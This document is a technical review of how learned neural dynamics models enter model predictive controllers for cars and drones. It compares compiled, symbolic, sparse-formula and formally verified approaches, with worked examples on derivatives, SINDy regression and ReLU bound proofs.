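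*Learning for CasADi* (Salzmann, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2023) describes L4CasADi, a tool that traces a PyTorch network by recording the operations the network performs. It also traces the network's Jacobian and Hessian, and stores all three traces. It then generates C++ code to evaluate them and compiles this code into a shared library, a file of machine code that other programs can call. CasADi treats the library as a single function with known first and second derivatives, and can combine it with ordinary equations through the chain rule. Unlike a local approximation, this function equals the network everywhere.

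The paper also criticises the earlier method because passing in derivatives from outside works only with certain optimisation algorithms and adds time for moving data between CasADi and PyTorch.

Calling PyTorch takes some time even when the network is small, so L4CasADi offers a naive mode, which rebuilds the network from CasADi's own operations and copies in the weights. The result compiles to plain C and doesn't call PyTorch. Ecosyste.ms' *Learning 4 CasADi Framework*, a copy of the project's documentation, recommends this mode for networks smaller than three hidden layers of 64 units. A single specialist in the symbolic ensemble is exactly that size, though the eight specialists together are far larger.

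Several groups have written small networks as CasADi expressions. *Context-Aware Deep Lagrangian Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the naive mode on a real robot arm. The predictive controller updates the planned torques 50 times a second, and a simple feedback loop corrects them 1,000 times a second. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) also uses CasADi expressions, for networks with three layers of 32 units running on a Jetson Nano. With a network this small, an engineer can keep a readable symbolic source and still compile it.

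Version 2 of L4CasADi added batching, which made one of the project's examples 5 to 10 times faster. Batching assumes that the output at one point doesn't depend on the input at another, which holds for a dynamics model. By default, the tool also now computes second derivatives of a weighted sum of the network's outputs instead of the full Hessian. This gives one matrix instead of one per output and is enough for most solvers.

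### Why the solver takes the same steps

L4CasADi's batching doesn't combine with acados's own method of computing derivatives in parallel. *L4acados* (2024) presents a tool that avoids this problem. At each SQP iteration, a user-supplied Python module evaluates the learned model at all planning points at once and passes the values and Jacobians directly to acados.

This looks like Real-time Neural MPC again, with the same small error from the local approximation. But under two conditions there is no error at all. The first is that the network's output $g$ adds to the predicted next state after the integration, so that

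$$F(z) = f(z) + g(z)$$

where $f$ is the physics model. At the current guess $\bar z$, the solver receives only the straight-line version of the network:

$$\hat g(z) = g(\bar z) + J(\bar z)(z - \bar z)$$

At $z=\bar z$ the second term vanishes, so $\hat g$ equals $g$. Both also have the same slope there, $J(\bar z)$. The solver therefore gets the same $A_k$, $B_k$ and predicted next state as it would from the whole network.

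The other part of each round is the Hessian of the cost. Its exact form is

$$H_k = \nabla^2 \ell(\bar z_k) + \nabla^2\left[\lambda_{k+1}^\top F(\bar z_k)\right]$$

where $\lambda_{k+1}$ weighs the dynamics equations by how much they matter to the cost. The second term contains the curvature of the network, and a straight line has none, so here $\hat g$ and $g$ would give different answers. The second condition is that the solver leaves this term out, as the Gauss–Newton approximation does. Then the two problems agree in every number and have the same solution. The tool evaluates the network again at the new guess, the next two problems agree as well, and so on until the solver stops. The whole sequence of guesses, which specialists call the iterates, is identical apart from rounding.

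Real-time Neural MPC doesn't meet the first condition when it uses Runge–Kutta, because the network is inside the integrator, which evaluates the model at points other than $\bar z$. The drag example above shows this kind of error. The result would also fail if the solver reused old Jacobians for several iterations, or accepted steps only after testing the linear model at other points. If the solver used exact second derivatives, as is usually recommended for IPOPT, it would also need the network's Hessian.

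Acados is designed to allow this kind of arrangement. Baumgärtner's *Differentiable NMPC with acados* lists support for a custom Jacobian or Hessian approximation among the solver's features.

Batching matters more as plans get longer. Calling the network separately for each planning point takes time roughly proportional to the number of points, whereas evaluating 40 points in one batch takes much less than 40 times as long as evaluating one. The scaling tests in *L4acados* compare the tool with L4CasADi in this respect.

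The paper also reports a test on a full-scale car, which the symbolic ensemble has not had. The learned model in that test was a Gaussian process, not a neural network. Since acados receives the same kind of numbers from either model, the test is still evidence that the interface works, but it doesn't give a solve time for a neural network on a real car.

### How much has to cross the boundary

Some recent controllers pass even less to the solver. *Pre-Solve Horizon Sampling of Frozen Acceleration Residuals for Quadrotor NMPC* (Sun, 2026) supplies only the network's values, not its derivatives. The network has one layer of 32 units and corrects a simulated drone's accelerations. One version evaluates the network at the current state and holds the result constant throughout the 0.4-second plan. The other evaluates it at each of the 20 points of the previous plan.

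Over 220 simulated flights with a sideways push, holding one value reduced the average tracking error by 4.4 per cent, and evaluating each point reduced it by 7.8 per cent. The second version did better in 217 of the 220 flights. But both made tracking worse in all 55 hovering cases, and most of the improvement came after the push had ended. Sun doesn't compare either version with one that passes derivatives, so it is unclear how much derivatives would have added. They may not add much when the network makes a small correction to a good physics model. They are harder to do without when the network supplies all of the accelerations, as in the symbolic ensemble, because without them the solver would have no information about how steering affects the car's turning.

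Exact derivatives are not guaranteed to be useful to the solver. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses a large PyTorch network to describe nearby obstacles and connects it to acados through L4CasADi. The controller runs one round of SQP per period. It needed strong regularisation, which makes the solver take shorter steps, and the paper reports that this strongly affected stability. The paper attributes the need to the combination of the network's size and the single-round scheme, which depends on the previous plan being a good starting guess.

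*μMPC* (2026) avoids recomputing the model's derivatives by using a Koopman model, which describes the system in a larger set of learned coordinates where the dynamics are linear. The derivatives are then the same everywhere, so the software can do much of the solver's linear algebra before deployment. With limits on the controls only, the median solve took under 3.2 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano, even for 100-step plans. A fixed linear model should also be easier to audit, because there is one table of derivatives to check instead of a new one at every point. The difficulty is then ensuring that the linear model is accurate enough, which is a serious question for a skidding tyre.

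A controller can also work without online optimisation. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) describes one that computes its commands directly from a learned correction. It tracked as well as a neural predictive controller on the same hardware, with a twentieth of the computation. Even a well-compiled network takes a lot of computation inside an optimiser, but keeping within limits such as track edges is harder without one.

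### What an auditor can still check

The obvious objection is that compiled code is opaque. Even the CasADi graph shows the whole network as a single node with inputs and outputs.

The manufacturer can still keep the trained weights, the original PyTorch network, the three traces, the generated C++ source and a record of the software versions that produced the library. An auditor can then rebuild the library and compare its outputs with the original network's on as many inputs as they like. They can check the Jacobian separately by slightly raising and lowering each input and measuring the change in the outputs. This check is useful because a mistake in the derivative code could lead to bad plans even when the predictions are correct.

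The controller can also log everything the network passes to the solver. For the race car's three accelerations, that is three values and 24 slopes per planning step, or 405 numbers for a 15-step plan. At 50 plans a second in double precision, this comes to about 160 kilobytes per second, which a typical onboard computer could store.

With such a log, investigators could feed the recorded states to a symbolic copy of the network after the event, confirm that it gives the recorded derivatives, and trace those derivatives operation by operation. Where the conditions for identical iterates hold, they could also rerun the solver and should get the same plans. Speed would hardly matter, since even at half a second per plan, a minute of driving would take less than half an hour to replay. The procedure is untested in these papers, but it would recover most of what the symbolic ensemble offers without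 slowing the controller during driving.

How closely a replay matches depends on the numerical method. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) compares runs of the same programs on a workstation and a Jetson AGX Orin, for planning problems with timed requirements and no neural model. Solves with exact second derivatives gave the same answers on both machines apart from rounding. A baseline that estimated the Hessian from successive steps took a different number of steps on the Jetson, and its solutions differed by up to 0.0014. Batching and GPUs can also cause small differences by changing the order in which a processor adds numbers, so an auditor should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

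A symbolic model isn't always readable, even when it contains no neural network. *Autonomous Block Assembly for Boom Cranes with Passive Joint Dynamics* (2026) reports that writing out the physical equations of motion in the traditional way often produces hundreds of megabytes of code, particularly for the Hessian. The crane's engineers instead used a compact recursive algorithm from an existing library, which a reviewer would probably rather check than the expanded formula.

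With this approach, the auditor has to trust more software, including L4CasADi's code generator, the C++ compiler and, outside naive mode, PyTorch's large runtime library. Acados is written in C with few dependencies, but L4acados needs Python while the controller runs. According to the L4CasADi documentation, its real-time variant also works only in Python and can't generate C++ code. Engineers who want the fastest batched derivatives may therefore end up with a bigger and less predictable program on the vehicle.

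Conversion tools can also be rather improvised. *WarpMPC* (2026) moves CasADi functions to JAX, another machine-learning framework, by replacing strings in the C code that CasADi generates. The compiled result runs about ten times faster than the output of two earlier converters. The translation may well be correct, but an auditor would want to test it thoroughly, because one wrong substitution could change a derivative without stopping the program.

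Online learning makes the record harder to keep because investigators would need the weights from every update to reconstruct a decision. In *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025), the controller retrains its network during operation, and L4CasADi regenerates the CasADi graph for the updated network. Frozen specialists avoid this problem, compiled or not.

Replay also can't show what the processor did. If a memory fault or a compiler error corrupted one derivative during a drive, the log would contain the wrong number and the symbolic copy would give the right one. Investigators would know that something had gone wrong in the compiled program but would have to look for the cause in machine code.

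## The case for keeping equations

Symbolic and compiled controllers both plan with a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret. Some engineers instead give the solver a short formula in physical terms, and use data only to set its coefficients or choose its terms. A short formula risks leaving out some of the machine's behavior.

### Estimating friction on a full-size car

The simplest version fixes the equations and updates a few parameters during the drive. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, names recursive least squares and Kalman filters as the usual estimators. Both predict the next measurement with the current parameters and then correct the parameters in proportion to the error:

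$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + K_k\,(y_k - \hat y_k)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the parameters, $y_k$ is the measurement, $\hat y_k$ is the prediction, and the gain $K_k$ sets how strongly the estimator reacts to the difference $y_k - \hat y_k$. With a high gain, the estimator follows a change of road quickly but also follows noise.

Dallas, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *A hierarchical adaptive nonlinear model predictive control approach*, tested this on a Lexus LC 500 on a racetrack. Their bicycle model has 11 states, including the brake torques and the load that shifts between the axles. Its tyre force grows with slip $\sigma$ as

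$$F = C\sigma - \frac{C^2\sigma^2}{3\mu F_z} + \frac{C^3\sigma^3}{27(\mu F_z)^2}$$

until the tyre slides, after which the force stays at $\mu F_z$. $C$ is the tyre's stiffness and $F_z$ is the load on it.

The first term doesn't contain $\mu$, so the force in a gentle turn gives little information about friction. When $C\sigma$ is a tenth of the load, halving $\mu$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the force by only 3 per cent. When $C\sigma$ equals the load, the same change lowers it by 32 per cent. Harder driving therefore gives more information, but an estimator can't safely rely on it to learn the whole tyre curve. Berntorp, Quirynen and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Tracking for Autonomous Vehicles on Varying Road Surfaces*, point out that this would mean driving in the unstable region with a model that hasn't converged yet. This is a good reason to fix the shape of the curve and estimate as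 few numbers as possible.

The Lexus used an unscented Kalman filter, which runs several nearby guesses through the full nonlinear model, to estimate front and rear friction. The filter ran 62.5 times a second on measurements of speed, yaw rate and sideslip (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of motion). The engineers ran it twice from each of three initial friction guesses, the lowest being 0.7, and all six runs settled near similar values. But the car was using up to about 90 or 95 per cent of the friction available according to the model, and everyday driving would give the filter weaker signals.

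Adapting the friction estimate improved both speed and path tracking. With friction fixed too low, at 0.85, the car averaged 26.1 metres per second, against 26.9 when the filter could correct the same starting value. Fixed values of about 1.0, which the engineers had found to work very well around the track, overestimated the grip in one hairpin. The tyres saturated, the solver failed to converge for part of the turn, and the car strayed an average of 1.4 metres from its path, compared with 0.43 metres with adaptation.

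The controller used CasADi and IPOPT, like the symbolic ensemble's. Solving for a 20-point plan covering 120 metres took 31.3 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. To allow for this delay, the controller plans from where it predicts the car will be in 50 milliseconds. At the track's top speed of 39 metres per second, the car travels about two metres in that time. The controller in a 2024 paper by the same four engineers (Thompson, Dallas, Goh and Balachandran), which also covers obstacle avoidance, took about 35 milliseconds per solve, according to Spotorno and colleagues. The symbolic ensemble needed over half a second for a model with six states. The computers and tasks differ, so the ratio between these times means little, but of the two approaches, only a physics model with online adaptation has controlled a real car near its limits.

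The estimated parameter is slightly less interpretable than it looks. The estimate of front friction, $\mu$, fell to 0.93 in the middle of the track, and Dallas and colleagues suggest uneven heating, changes in the surface or errors in the map of the road's slopes as possible causes. If the map was wrong, the filter was adjusting $\mu$ to compensate. That helps the car drive well, but an auditor who reads $\mu$ as a property of the asphalt would be mistaken.

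### A network that only estimates coefficients

An engineer can use a neural network as the estimator. Chrosniak, Ning and Behl (2023), in *Deep Dynamics*, feed a network the last few states and inputs of a race car, and it returns 17 coefficients for the bicycle model. These cover the tyres, the drivetrain, drag and rotational inertia. Mass and the distances to the axles come from a garage. A final layer, which they call the Physics Guard, keeps each coefficient within a range that engineers consider plausible:

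$$\hat\Phi = \sigma(z)\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min}) + \Phi_{\min}$$

Here $z$ is the network's raw output and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The tyre constant $C$, for instance, has a range of 0.5 to 2. A raw output of 0 gives 1.25, an output of 5 gives 1.99, and no output can give more than 2.

The controller computes the coefficients once and holds them constant throughout the plan. The solver therefore never differentiates through the network, which allows the network to be large. The version for a simulated 1:43-scale car has 16 hidden layers of 436 units and nearly three million weights, over 40 times as many as the symbolic ensemble. It runs about 700 times a second on a desktop graphics card.

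In simulation the method recovered most coefficients closely. For example, it estimated the front tyre's $B$ at 5.566, when the true value was 5.579. For a full-scale Indy car, Chrosniak and colleagues trained the network on laps of a road course in Indianapolis and tested it on laps of the Las Vegas Motor Speedway. Its predictions over 0.6 seconds ended an average of 0.38 metres from the car's actual position. The average was 0.55 metres for the best version of an earlier model, which also estimates tyre coefficients but doesn't bound them. That model also produced some impossible coefficients, such as a negative peak force for the rear tyre.

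The driving test took place only in the small-car simulator. Deep Dynamics lapped in 5.38 seconds without leaving the track, while versions of the earlier model took 5.94 to 6.16 seconds and left it two or three times. Those versions used a separate, simpler throttle controller, so the improvement isn't entirely due to the model. The true coefficients also stayed constant in the simulator, so the test doesn't show how quickly the network would detect a wet road.

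An auditor still can't explain why the network produced a particular value of $B$. But the network affects the plan only through 17 bounded numbers with physical meanings, which the controller can log and a person can check.

### Letting the data choose the terms

For some machines nobody has written a good formula. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) looks for one by regression. The engineer lists candidate terms, such as powers, products and sines of the states and inputs, and evaluates them on recorded data to form a table $\Theta(X,U)$. The method then looks for a few coefficients $\Xi$ that reproduce the measured rates of change $\dot X$:

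$$\min_{\Xi}\ \tfrac12\left\|\dot X - \Theta(X,U)\,\Xi\right\|^2 + \lambda R(\Xi)$$

The penalty $R$ favours formulas with few terms. In practice, many users fit all the coefficients by least squares, delete those below a threshold, refit the rest, and repeat until none fall below the threshold.

Take a sled on a spring, with position $p$ and velocity $v$. Suppose the true law is $\dot v = -2p - 0.5v$, where the second term is friction, and the candidates are $p$, $v$ and $pv$. Four slightly noisy measurements, taken at $(p,v) = (1,1), (1,-1), (-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, give:

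$$\begin{bmatrix}-2.4\\-1.6\\1.5\\2.6\end{bmatrix}\approx\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-1&-1\\-1&1&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\xi_p\\ \xi_v\\ \xi_{pv}\end{bmatrix}$$

Least squares gives $\xi_p=-2.025$, $\xi_v=-0.475$ and $\xi_{pv}=0.075$. A threshold of 0.08 removes the false term $pv$. Refitting usually shifts the remaining coefficients, but here they stay the same because the columns are independent. The result is $\dot v=-2.025p-0.475v$, and the same procedure gives $\dot p = v$. The coefficients appear directly in the Jacobian that a solver would use for planning, so an auditor could check every derivative by eye.

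The false term nearly stayed in the model. The ensemble form of SINDy is designed to catch such cases by fitting many models to random resamples of the data and checking how closely they agree. A simple version for the sled leaves out one measurement at a time. The four resulting fits put $\xi_p$ between −2.05 and −2.00 and $\xi_v$ between −0.50 and −0.45, so all four keep both true terms. The coefficient of $pv$ is 0.05 in two fits and 0.10 in the other two, so only two keep the false term. A rule that keeps only terms found in most of the models would remove it. *Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) reports that the ensemble method needs less data and tolerates more noise than ordinary SINDy. The spread between models also shows where more data would help most.

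### SINDy in control

Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017) extended SINDy to MPC in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*. They tested it on a chaotic system, a simple model of an F8 aircraft and a model of HIV treatment. They report that SINDy models controlled these systems better than neural networks did, needed much less data, and took less computation to train and run. The intended use was a machine that changes suddenly, for example through damage, so that a new model must be learned from a few seconds of data. When there is too little data even for SINDy, they suggest using a linear model until more is available. These comparisons are nine years old and are best read as evidence about small systems with little data.

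Any method that learns from data collected under feedback faces another problem. If the controller always sets its input as a function of the state, say $u=-3p$, then the columns for $u$ and $p$ are proportional, and no regression can separate the effect of the input from that of the position. One remedy is to add noise or occasional kicks to the input. This is easy on a laboratory rig but much less attractive on a car near the limit of its grip, where it means deliberately jerking the steering wheel.

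In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error. It trains mostly in an ensemble of SINDy models, which takes little computation to run, and only occasionally in the full simulation. They report performance comparable to leading neural methods with far fewer interactions with the full simulation. They then fit a sparse formula to the trained neural controller, and this formula is orders of magnitude smaller than the original network.

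*Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) notes that the method has so far not scaled to systems with many states. One reason is that the number of candidate terms grows quickly with the number of variables. Two variables give 10 polynomial terms of degree three or less, the race car's six states and two inputs give 165, and the Lexus's 11 states and four inputs give 816.

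### A controller that is itself a short formula

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, use sparse formulas for both the model and the controller. They first fit the model by matching its predicted trajectories to recorded ones, so they do not have to estimate rates of change. For a system of two connected water tanks, they used 2,000 runs of five steps each and a library of 15 candidate terms. Over 50 steps, the models of all three test systems stayed within 0.0014 of the true states.

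They then train the controller by simulating it with the identified model, measuring how well it does the task, and adjusting its coefficients. Terms with small coefficients drop out during training. The table compares the trained controller with a neural controller trained on the same model, over 500 test scenarios. The error is the mean squared error, in thousandths.

| Task | Terms in the formula | Error, formula | Error, network |
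|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks | 6 | 0.012 | 0.144 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3 | 49.9 | 41.0 |
| Moving around an obstacle | 12 | 4.75 | 0.298 |

The formula was 12 times more accurate than the neural model on the tanks, about as accurate on the oscillator and 16 times less accurate on the obstacle task, where it also clipped the obstacle in one scenario. So a short formula is sometimes less accurate, but it would have been hard to guess when from the equations, because the obstacle task has the simplest dynamics of the three.

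For the tanks, the formula for the valve that splits the inflow is

$$-4.2401\cos 2x_1 + 4.2429\cos 2x_2$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels of the upper and lower tanks. The coefficients are almost equal and opposite, so the valve sends water to the lower tank only when the upper one is fuller. With levels of 0.50 and 0.45, for example, it comes to 0.35. An operator could check this rule against common sense in a minute, and the oscillator's three-term formula is short enough for a stability proof by hand.

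The formulas take 17 microseconds to evaluate and occupy less than 0.1 kilobytes, while the networks take 28 to 30 microseconds and occupy 5 kilobytes. Optimising with IPOPT takes between 0.3 and 8.4 milliseconds per control step. Most of the speed therefore comes from not optimising online, an advantage the small networks share. The memory saving is larger but only matters on very small processors. These figures don't show how fast MPC would run with a sparse dynamics model, because neither learned controller solves an optimisation problem online.

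### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) that Spotorno and colleagues want to try next are also meant to be readable. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) explains that a KAN instead learns a separate curve for each connection, usually a spline, which is a smooth chain of short polynomials. The nodes only add up the curves' outputs. A person can plot each curve and, if it looks like a cubic or a sine, replace it with that function. If every curve can be replaced this way, the whole network becomes a formula.

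The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_q \phi_q\Big(\sum_p \psi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem doesn't guarantee that its component functions are interpretable. *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics* (2026) notes that the inner functions are often far from smooth, which would make them useless to a solver that needs derivatives. Practical Kolmogorov-Arnold networks use smooth splines instead, so their representation is approximate.

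*Empirical Stability Analysis of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Hard-Constrained Recurrent Physics-Informed Discovery* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2026), a later paper by two of the white-box authors, reports discouraging results for KANs. Each network was given the known part of an oscillator's equations and had to learn the missing force. This was $-0.3x^3$ for the Duffing oscillator, which depends on position alone, and $(1-x^2)v$ for the Van der Pol oscillator, which is a product of position and velocity terms. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 training runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.

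| Network | Parameters | Duffing | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 120 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| KAN | 240 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| KAN | 480 | 0.47 | −0.60 |
| Ordinary network | 105 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary network | 337 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary network | 4,417 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The smallest KAN did at least as well as an ordinary network of similar size, but larger ordinary networks did better and larger KANs often failed to train properly. Products are difficult for KANs because their nodes only add. A KAN has to build $xv$ from something like

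$$xv=\tfrac14\left[(x+v)^2-(x-v)^2\right]$$

which takes two layers of well-matched curves. The bicycle model is full of products, such as $v_y\omega$ and $F_{f,y}\cos\delta$, so the same difficulty would probably arise in the white-box controller.

Even in the easy case, the formula was only roughly right. The example fit for the Duffing oscillator was $-0.234x^3$, which understates the force by 22 per cent, and only 38 per cent of runs recovered the cubic shape. According to the paper, newer kinds of KAN may do better, though usually with more computation.

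The study doesn't time the networks or use them in a controller, so it leaves open whether KANs would shorten the half-second solve. Evaluating a cubic spline takes several multiplications where an ordinary connection takes one, so a KAN would need far fewer connections to be faster. The plan is also somewhat odd, because the specialists learned from data that the bicycle model generated, and a perfectly successful KAN would recover the equations the engineers started with.

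### When the formula is wrong

A library can't return a term that isn't in it. Tyres are a good example, because the constants $B$ and $C$ sit inside the arctangent and the sine, where a linear regression can't adjust them. Suppose an engineer offers SINDy only powers of the slip angle and records only gentle driving. With the constants of the simulated car in *Deep Dynamics*, and the simplified tyre formula, the best cubic is close to

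$$F \approx D\,(6.7\alpha - 119\alpha^3)$$

At a slip angle of 3 degrees, the cubic approximation is accurate to within half a per cent. At 17 degrees, the true force is about $0.94D$, but the cubic gives about $-1.1D$, which is in the opposite direction, so a controller that relied on it in a skid would steer the wrong way.

Defenders of equations would reply that engineers shouldn't use SINDy for physics they already know. They can write down the tyre curve and estimate its constants, as Chrosniak and colleagues do, and use the regression to find what remains. A missing physical term can also be easy to add. On the Lexus, the brakes press harder on one side than the other in a turn, which twists the car. When Dallas and colleagues left this twist out of the model, the car ran past the edge of the track in a test corner. With one extra term, it stayed on the track and carried more speed.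 But someone has to know enough to add that term, and Nghiem and colleagues object that models of this kind take considerable expertise and often leave out nonlinear effects, which makes them less accurate.

Poor data can also lead to the wrong terms. In the sled example, a fourth candidate $p^2v$ would have had the same column as $v$, because $p^2=1$ at all four points. The regression could have returned $-0.475p^2v$ with an equally good fit, but at $p=2$ this formula gives four times the friction of the right one. Resampling can't fix this, because the two columns are identical in every resample. Only measurements at other positions can distinguish the terms. A badly chosen threshold can also produce the wrong model. A threshold of 0.5 would have deleted the friction term, so the modeled sled would never stop.

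Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that false discoveries may occur when the data don't meet the conditions for reliable recovery. Ensembles and trajectory-based fitting reduce the effect of noise. However, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa leave noisy data and unsuitable libraries to future work, so the very small model errors they report are a best case.

A formula can also be short, readable and unsafe. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa took the 12 terms of their obstacle-avoiding controller and refitted the coefficients to imitate the neural controller, as *SINDy-RL* does. The imitation hit the obstacle in 61 per cent of scenarios, against 0.2 per cent for the formula trained on the task itself. Its actions were off by at most 0.08 in places the network had visited, but it soon drifted elsewhere, where the error reached 0.35. The network had passed so close to the obstacle that there was no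 room for such errors. Both formulas have the same terms, and nobody could tell from reading them which one was safe. Any plan to train a network first and turn it into a formula afterwards could fail in the same way.

Readable parameters give a reviewer something to compare with outside evidence. For the real Indy car, the manufacturer estimated the rotational inertia at 1,000 kilogram square metres. The Deep Dynamics network's estimates averaged 1,938, close to the upper limit of 2,000 set by the Physics Guard. The high value may compensate for something the model omits, such as the banking of the track, or the manufacturer's figure may be off. An engineer who knew that figure would notice the discrepancy and could measure the car to settle it. A network that predicts accelerations directly has no inertia parameter to compare, because the same error would be spread over its weights.

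## The case for verifying and guarding the network instead of reading it

An engineer who spots an implausible inertia value has found one error, and only on the laps where the network made it. Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to try to prove statements about every lap the car could drive. When the verifier can't find a proof, engineers add a simple backup controller that takes over if something looks wrong.

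The verifier works from the trained weights, usually in a standard file format called ONNX, so the car can run a compiled copy of the network. Verification therefore adds proof work for the engineers but no planning time on the car.

### Bounding a small network

Take a network with one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

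$$y = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

The output $y$ is zero for negative $x$, then climbs to 0.5 and stays there, a bit like a tyre force that saturates. Suppose an engineer needs a proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. This is easy to see from the formula, but verification requires a method that also works for hundreds of units.

Interval bounds are the quickest to compute. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's lies between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ is at most $1-0=1$. This bound is correct but too loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at $x=1$, where the second unit isn't zero.

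Linear bounds do better because they keep track of $x$. The first unit's output never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$. The second's never falls below $k(x-0.5)$, for any slope $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, the $x$ terms cancel:

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x-0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

With $k=0$ the bound would be 1 again, so it pays to search for a good slope.

Since 0.75 is still more than 0.6, the verifier splits the problem. If $x\le 0$, both units output zero and $y=0$. If $x\ge 0$, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and the line with $k=1$ gives $y \le x-(x-0.5) = 0.5$. Neither case exceeds 0.6, which completes the proof. If the bound in either case had still exceeded 0.6, the verifier would have split that case again, continuing until it proved the property or found an input that breaks it. This procedure is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks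 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's best tools combine it with linear bounds and run on GPUs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for the slopes by gradient ascent.

### Why some proofs take so long

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases to check, and there is good reason to think that no verifier can always avoid this growth.

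The reason is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". This condition fails only when $c$ is true and the other two are false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the ReLU unit $\max(0,\,c-a-b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1. The conditions can then all be satisfied exactly when the network can produce a certain output. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

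The competition included 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. So the worst case is a poor predictor of how hard a particular network will be to verify, and so is size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On another set of image networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

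Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units could be either on or off. On a set that mixed original networks with rewritten copies, PyRAT, one of the strongest verifiers, solved only 78 per cent, while α,β-CROWN solved all of it. So an engineer can't estimate the proof effort from the physics alone.

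### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally stored the advice for each situation in lookup tables, which took up so much memory that researchers trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but the networks also give advice for every situation between those entries.

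Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the first attempts, checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer called Vibecheck each resolved all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN usually took less than 2.5 seconds on a cloud machine with a GPU, not counting 5.6 seconds to start up, although one proof took 12.9 seconds. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

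Each specialist in the symbolic ensemble has 192 hidden units, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and all eight together have 1,536. Simple bounds on each specialist may therefore take seconds or minutes to prove. This is a guess, because the specialists use tanh. Tanh has no on and off cases to list, so the verifier has to split ranges of values instead, which α,β-CROWN can do.

An auditor who accepts such a proof also has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one early prototype, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck came second and gave none, even though its developers say they had AI write the code.

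Rounding can also make verifiers contradict each other. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. On 50 adaptive-cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably due to a new rule for borderline cases, under which a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but can't overturn a proof. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

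### Bounding a derivative over a whole region

An auditor can use a symbolic graph to trace a derivative at one point, but the methods above can bound the derivative at every point in a region, which may be the more useful kind of "verifiable derivative" for a safety argument.

In the small network, the slope of $y$ is $s_1 - s_2$, where each $s$ is 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. Interval bounds alone show only that the slope is between −1 and 1. Splitting into cases shows that the second unit is never on while the first is off, so the slope is always 0 or 1. If $x$ were slip and $y$ were force, this would prove that more slip never reduces the force, and a solver using the slope would never encounter a negative one.

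The same result gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the output never changes by more than the input does. The slope of a tanh unit is $1-\tanh^2 z$. If the verifier has bounded $z$ between 0.5 and 1, the slope lies between 0.42 and 0.79. The verifier can combine such ranges with the weights layer by layer.

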